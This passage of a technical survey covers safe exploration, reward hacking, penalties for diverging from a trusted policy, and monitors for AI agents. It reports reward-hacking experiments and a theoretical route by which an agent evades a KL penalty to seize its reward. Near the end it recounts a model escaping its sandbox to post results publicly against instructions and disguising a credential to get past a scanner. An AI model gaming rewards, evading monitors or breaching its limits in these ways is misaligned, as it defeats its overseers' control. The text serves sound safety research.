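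The theorem also applies only in the long run, so a robot used for only a year may never encounter the trap. Most practical agents explore far less than the theorem requires. For example, an agent that acts at random with probability 1/*t* at step *t* can miss effects that show up only at ever longer intervals, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in this sense. The theorem doesn't imply that such an agent will be destroyed, though it may still be destroyed by accident.

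Cohen and colleagues' agent, *Mentee*, leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who can choose actions on its behalf. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In exchange, it is not guaranteed to reach the best possible performance. In a simple test environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

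Mentee asks for exploration according to how much it expects to learn, measured by how far its beliefs about the world would shift. This measure differs from novelty when the world is noisy. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The expected information from one toss is about 0.31 bits. Once a tail appears, the agent knows that the coin is fair and expects to learn nothing more from tossing it, even though the next toss is still unpredictable. The agent would also stop expecting to learn from a screen of random images, provided it has a hypothesis that the images are random.

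Relying on a mentor shifts the danger of exploration to the mentor but does not remove it, because someone still has to try the unfamiliar action or know enough to avoid it. ThriftyDAgger and similar systems request help in unfamiliar states, mainly to complete the task, while Mentee relies on the mentor for all its exploration. A mentor who knows where the ice is can keep the robot away from it, but one who has never seen a bridge is in much the same position as the robot when it reaches one.

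### Unresolved disagreements

Researchers still disagree about whether safe exploration should consider novelty when a cost signal is available. Wendl and colleagues define safety by the cost, so they count an unfamiliar event with zero cost as safe. Müller and colleagues warn that a suitable objective is hard, if not impossible, to design in complicated settings, and that an agent may competently pursue the wrong one. For example, a forest fire beside the road adds nothing to the car's cost until it reaches the road. Their argument is a good reason to keep a separate detector that reports to a person, but a weaker reason to penalize novelty in the agent's reward, which would also discourage harmless discoveries.

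The published comparisons don't show whether a novelty penalty or a cost budget would prevent more accidents on the same task. Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER only with other methods that use a cost signal, and Zhang and colleagues compared detectors with each other without measuring harm.

The role of resets is also unsettled. Most experiments return the agent to a safe starting point after each episode. Cohen and colleagues instead consider environments that never restart, because they want results that apply to advanced agents in the real world. Wendl and colleagues list learning from a single uninterrupted run as an open problem.

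There is also no agreed point at which an unfamiliar state becomes normal. García and Fernández's rule can accept all the states near a single stored case. A statistical standard requires much more evidence. To be 95% confident that a bridge causes a fall on fewer than one crossing in 10,000, the robot needs about 30,000 crossings without a fall, assuming that the crossings are independent. By then, a penalty that shrinks like 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of crossings, has fallen to about 0.6% of its original size.

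## Detecting policies that behave unlike a trusted one

An agent can also behave strangely in an ordinary situation. Suppose a self-driving car has to merge from an on-ramp into normal highway traffic, but stops on the ramp and stays there. The policy is odd, even though the road, the other cars and the physics are the same as in training.

Behaviour like this often comes from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a *proxy* reward (a measurable stand-in for its designers' goal) but does badly on the goal itself.

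### Sudden shifts in larger agents

The stopped car comes from an experiment by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic restrictions, dose insulin and play the Atari game *Riverraid*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these tasks and measured each agent's performance by a true reward that it never received in training.

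In the merging task, the true reward favoured short commutes and the proxy favoured a high average speed. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp, which can earn a higher proxy reward. As a hypothetical example, if merging slows all 20 cars to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If one car stays on the ramp and the other 19 drive at 30, the average is 28.5, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

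The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. With four of those five, behaviour changed abruptly once the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. Longer training had a more gradual effect. In *Riverraid*, it raised both rewards at first and then lowered the true one. Abrupt changes make testing harder because smaller versions of an agent may behave well right up to the size where the change occurs. Checking that the proxy usually agrees with the true reward doesn't help much either, since reward hacking also occurred where the two had a strong positive correlation.

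### Comparing actions with a trusted policy

Pan and colleagues framed the problem as a detection task called *Polynomaly*. The detector receives a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not optimal, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. One of the researchers labelled the policies by their true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which makes the task easier than in practice.

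Their detectors run the unknown policy and pause at regular intervals. At each pause, they compare the probabilities *P* that the unknown policy gives to its possible actions with the probabilities *Q* that the trusted policy gives in the same state. One measure of the difference starts from the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

This is infinite if *P* allows an action that *Q* rules out. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids the problem by comparing both policies with their average, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2:

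$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

The other measure, which Pan and colleagues call the *Hellinger distance*, is

$$H(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

If the trusted policy brakes with probability 10% and the unknown one with probability 90%, the first measure is 0.53 bits and the second is 0.40. Both are 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no action in common. A policy's anomaly score is either the mean or the range (largest minus smallest) of these values over the run.

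| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies | Problematic | AUROC, mean Jensen–Shannon | AUROC, mean Hellinger | AUROC, range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, goals wrongly weighted | 10 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 23 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 12 | 9 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
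| Pandemic, political cost left out | 13 | 6 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task. The mean and the range of the distance from the trusted policy do well on different tasks because they respond to different patterns. If a policy matches the trusted one on 99 steps and does something completely different on the hundredth, its mean distance is 0.01 and its range is 1. A policy that differs by 0.1 at every step has a mean of 0.1 and a range of zero. A designer who doesn't know which pattern to expect can't tell which score to use.

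The differences are also based on few policies. In the first row, seven problematic and three acceptable policies make 21 pairs, so the gap between 0.81 and 0.76 amounts to a single pair.

The two mean scores did little better than chance on the proxy that led cars to stop on the ramp, possibly because the detectors compare actions in the states that the unknown policy reaches. The trusted policy may rarely have stood still on a ramp, so its actions there may be a poor standard for comparison.

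These were simple baselines for small agents, and one of the trusted policies had a single layer of four units. Later researchers used the same traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators and made the comparison with a trusted policy part of training.

### A penalty on unusual actions

Developers of language models already train with such a comparison. Where AnoSeqs and MOReL penalise unfamiliar states, the usual penalty for language models applies to unfamiliar choices. If π<sub>ref</sub> is the *reference policy*, the agent maximises

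$$\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \tilde R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) \Big]$$

where *R̃* is the proxy reward and λ is the penalty weight. The penalty is an anomaly score for behaviour, with the reference policy as the standard of normality.

If a whole answer *x* counts as one action, the best policy under this penalty has a simple form, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives:

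$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{r(x)/\lambda}$$

The reference policy acts like a prior belief, and the reward *r* like evidence that revises it. Suppose the reference policy gives a nonsensical answer once in 1,000 times, and a flawed reward model scores that answer 10 points above the others. With λ = 1, training multiplies the answer's odds by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the new policy gives it 96% of the time. With λ = 2, the factor is about 148 and the new policy gives it 13% of the time. A large enough reward can therefore outweigh the penalty for any behaviour except one to which the reference policy assigns zero probability.

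### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

A penalty on each action can also miss consequences that build up. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) shows this in the insulin simulator, with a proxy that puts too much weight on saving money. Its example policy usually gives only slightly less insulin than the trusted one, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

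Suppose a trusted policy gives a patient a dose of insulin every five minutes, and the doses roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.1 units and a standard deviation of 0.05. A new policy lowers only the mean, to 0.09. The KL divergence for each dose is 0.01²/(2 × 0.05²), or 0.02, so a single dose is almost no evidence of which policy chose it. Over a day of 288 doses, though, the patient gets 2.88 fewer units on average. If each missing unit raises glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre and nothing corrects it, the patient's glucose ends the day 144 milligrams per decilitre higher.

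One way to catch such a drift is to check a quantity that accumulates. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) describes a small drone that flies unattended for weeks. The method learns how much energy the drone should have used since its last charge, given where it is now. The owner can then compare the drone's battery level with that estimate without storing a log of the flights.

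Laidlaw and colleagues compare everything the two policies do and encounter. A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time, with later steps counting for less, that it spends in each combination of state and action:

$$\mu_\pi(s, a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

They measure the difference between two occupancy measures by the *chi-squared divergence*:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi} \left[ \frac{\mu_\pi(s, a)}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s, a)} - 1 \right]$$

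The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy does things the reference policy rarely does. For two bell curves of equal width whose means are one standard deviation apart, the KL divergence is 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.7. At three standard deviations, they are 4.5 and about 8,100.

The chi-squared divergence also leads to a guarantee about the true reward *R*. Write *J*(π, *R*) for a policy's expected discounted return under that reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, and *J*(π, *R̃*) for the same quantity under the proxy. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation *r* over the states and actions that the reference policy visits, with standard deviations σ<sub>R̃</sub> and σ<sub>R</sub>. Then

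$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r} \left( \frac{J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\, \chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})} \right)$$

Suppose the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, and a policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If the policy's chi-squared divergence from the trusted policy is 1.2, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.66)/0.8, or 0.43 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may fall.

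Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no usual per-action penalty can offer such a guarantee. For almost any way of measuring and scaling the divergence, they construct an environment in which a policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward. As in the insulin example, the policy is slightly more likely to take one action at each step, and that action can lead to a state the agent can't leave.

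They then trained agents on flawed proxies and measured the true reward, where higher is better. The tomato task is a small grid world where a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because every plant appears watered from there.

| Task | Trusted policy | No penalty | Per-action KL penalty | Occupancy chi-squared penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
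| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin task, the per-action penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the trusted policy. The occupancy penalty achieved 86% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic task. These figures are medians of five runs at the best penalty weight for each method. Finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The occupancy penalties also worked well over a wider range of weights, so this limitation matters less for the comparison.

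For chatbots, the KL divergence over actions equals the KL divergence over states, because the state is the text so far and only one sequence of words leads to it. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ when language models use tools or hold long conversations.

In a follow-up, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train the agent against the worst of all the reward functions that have the given correlation with the proxy. If *G* is the proxy's improvement in standard deviations, their lower bound on the improvement in true reward is

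$$r\,G - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}$$

In the example with a divergence of 1.2, this gives 0.53 instead of 0.43. They report better worst-case reward than the earlier method in all their environments, though their method optimises worst-case reward. They also report a higher and steadier average reward across a large range of correlations.

Both methods need a value for *r*, which the designer has to guess because the true reward is unknown. Both bounds also assume that the new policy never does anything the reference policy has no chance of doing. Liu and colleagues note that for behavior outside that range, the correlation gives no information about the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad.

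### Better policies also look anomalous

A policy can't improve on the trusted one without behaving differently. The inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' proof makes this exact:

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{ref}})}$$

A policy that beats the trusted one by two standard deviations must therefore have a chi-squared divergence from it of at least 4. If a detector raises an alarm at 4, every policy that improves by more than two standard deviations will trigger it, along with many harmful ones. Detectors of unfamiliar states have the same problem with agents that explore.

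In one experiment, Pan and colleagues rewarded *Riverraid* agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents shot less and steered better than smaller ones. This made them unlike a small trusted policy, but the difference was harmless because they earned more of the true reward.

In the pandemic task, the larger agent imposed restrictions before many infections were visible, and it kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as reward hacking because early restrictions are politically damaging, and their true reward includes a penalty for that damage. A public health official might call the same policy an improvement. The policy is equally far from the trusted one on either view, so a detector can only flag it for a person to judge.

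### What a learned predictor can't rule out

The reference policy for a language model approximates the people its developers trust. Developers train a network to predict what those people would write, then penalise the agent for diverging from the network. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail for a very capable agent even if the network is an ideal predictor.

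An agent can behave like the predictor and still behave unlike the trusted people. Suppose the people never take a certain action, but the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The prediction is still good, since the divergence of the people from the predictor is only 0.01. An agent that copies the predictor takes the action 1% of the time. It has zero divergence from the predictor and receives no penalty, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

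A cautious predictor has to make errors of this kind in new situations, because it has no data on what the people would do in them. Cohen and colleagues study an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the people's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data and any simple event that has never happened, there is a twin hypothesis in which the people behave identically until the event and afterwards do whatever maximises the agent's reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. The twin gets less weight only because it is more complicated, and the weight halves with each extra bit in the program that describes it.

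An agent can exploit this by behaving normally until the event and then switching to the reward-maximising behaviour. If the twin's program is 20 bits longer, the total penalty for the switch is at most 20 bits, however long the new behaviour lasts. After the switch, the predictor comes to assign the new behaviour a high probability, so continuing it adds little to the penalty. The extra program is short if the reward function and the event are both easy to describe.

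More training data helps, but very slowly. There are always events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Under the theorem, an agent can still earn nearly maximal reward despite the penalty, which is dangerous only if the reward is so flawed that maximizing it would cause harm. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the reward from people.

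They tested parts of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. Another network scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent had a fixed budget of KL divergence for the whole conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), instead of a penalty weight.

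With a budget of 20 nats, the agent, as teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then fell silent too, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which gave half the maximum reward. The first few silences used much of the agent's budget, but after them the original model assigned silence a high probability, so staying silent used little more. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5, as judge, chose the original model's conversations over those of the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons, and over those of the 10-nat agent in 85%.

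Making the conversations longer with the same total budget lowered the average penalty per word, but the agent was silent about as often with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. The average penalty per word is therefore a misleading measure of how far an agent has moved from the trusted policy, and Cohen and colleagues recommend looking at the total instead.

### Replies to the objection

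One objection is that the theorem describes a predictor nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues accept this as the main limitation of their negative result, and say that their models were too weak to show the predicted failure in full. The teacher in their experiment did not wait for an unprecedented event, and its silence was at most rude. The experiment supports the narrower claim that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which the predictor assigns low probability and make it routine for a small one-time penalty.

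Another reply is to use a harsher penalty, such as chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. If the original model has a 1 in 22,026 chance of some behaviour and training makes it certain, the KL divergence is 10 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is 22,025. A limit on the chi-squared divergence would make such a switch much harder. Laidlaw and colleagues found a small benefit for chatbots, where the true reward was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty, 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.37 for the reference policy. But a harsher penalty still measures distance from the predictor, and it also penalises useful improvements more heavily.

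Cohen and colleagues address this with a different predictor, which keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and another gives "left" 60%, "right" 30% and "swerve" 10%. The lowest values are 60% for "left", 30% for "right" and zero for "swerve", which add up to 90%. The remaining 10% is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help.

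As long as the set includes a correct model of the people, an agent's divergence from this cautious predictor is at least as large as its divergence from the people. This rules out anything they would never do. In theory, the requests for help also become rare over time. But nobody knows how to compute such a predictor for a large language model, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend a small ensemble as a substitute where a catastrophe is possible. They add that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far an agent can surpass people.

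### Training against the detector

A detector of bad policies faces the same problem as a penalty on unfamiliar states. Pan and colleagues point out that once the detector is part of the reward, it has to withstand an agent that is in effect searching for its mistakes.

Suppose training could produce 1,000 policies, of which 100 exploit the proxy reward and earn more of it than any honest policy. A detector flags 95 of the 100 and raises no false alarms. Only five of the 905 policies it accepts, or 0.6%, are exploitative, so the detector looks excellent on a random sample. But if training selects the accepted policy with the highest proxy reward, it will always select one of those five. Selection alone produces this result, even if the agent has no information about the detector.

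Retraining the detector alongside the policy reduces the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their occupancy penalty with a network that learns to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. They update the network throughout training, so it gets examples of new behaviour as the policy changes. The network can still lag behind the policy or miss a difference that matters.

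Designers can also keep a second detector out of the reward and use it only for testing, so that the agent gets no direct reward for fooling it. But if the designers change the training whenever this detector raises an alarm, and stop when the alarms stop, they still select for policies that pass it, though much more weakly than a training algorithm would.

### Monitoring language-model agents

Language-model agents that use tools leave a record of each step, and recent detectors treat this record as a trajectory. Some check for deviation from normal runs, and others check for particular kinds of misconduct.

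*TraceAegis* (2025) belongs to the first group. It profiles an agent's behaviour from the inputs, outputs and order of its tool calls, then classifies a run as normal or abnormal. It doesn't need access to the agent's prompts or reasoning, which the operator of a commercial agent may be unable to see. Because it relies on tool calls alone, it can't detect a bad plan until the plan affects one.

*Trajectory Guard* (2026) also looks for deviation, using a recurrent network based on anomaly detection in computer logs. On synthetic benchmarks, it had an F1 score of 0.88 to 0.94 and took 32 milliseconds per check. Language model judges reached 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds. Isolation forests were fast but missed differences in meaning between plans.

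*TrajAD* (2026) describes an "anomaly" detector that learns from both correct and altered runs, rather than from normal runs alone. To make the altered runs, researchers changed a step in a correct run and completed the run from there. The detector checks the agent's run periodically and can halt the agent before its next step. It told the two kinds of run apart better than general-purpose language models, which struggled with the task. Because it learned from examples of errors, its accuracy on those errors is weak evidence of how well it would detect a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to include.

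OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model was told to post some results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. It paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory and can stop the session and alert the user.

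This monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary, and unusual behaviour alone doesn't trigger it. That choice suits a new model. Earlier models gave up when they met an obstacle, so a detector fitted to their runs would probably have flagged this one's persistence everywhere, including in legitimate work on long tasks. But a monitor that relies on a description of misconduct may miss harmful behaviour that the description doesn't cover.

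OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. One miss was a command that timed out before it could try to shut down every process the model had permission to stop. OpenAI published no detection or false-alarm rates. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been tuning the system to interrupt users less often.
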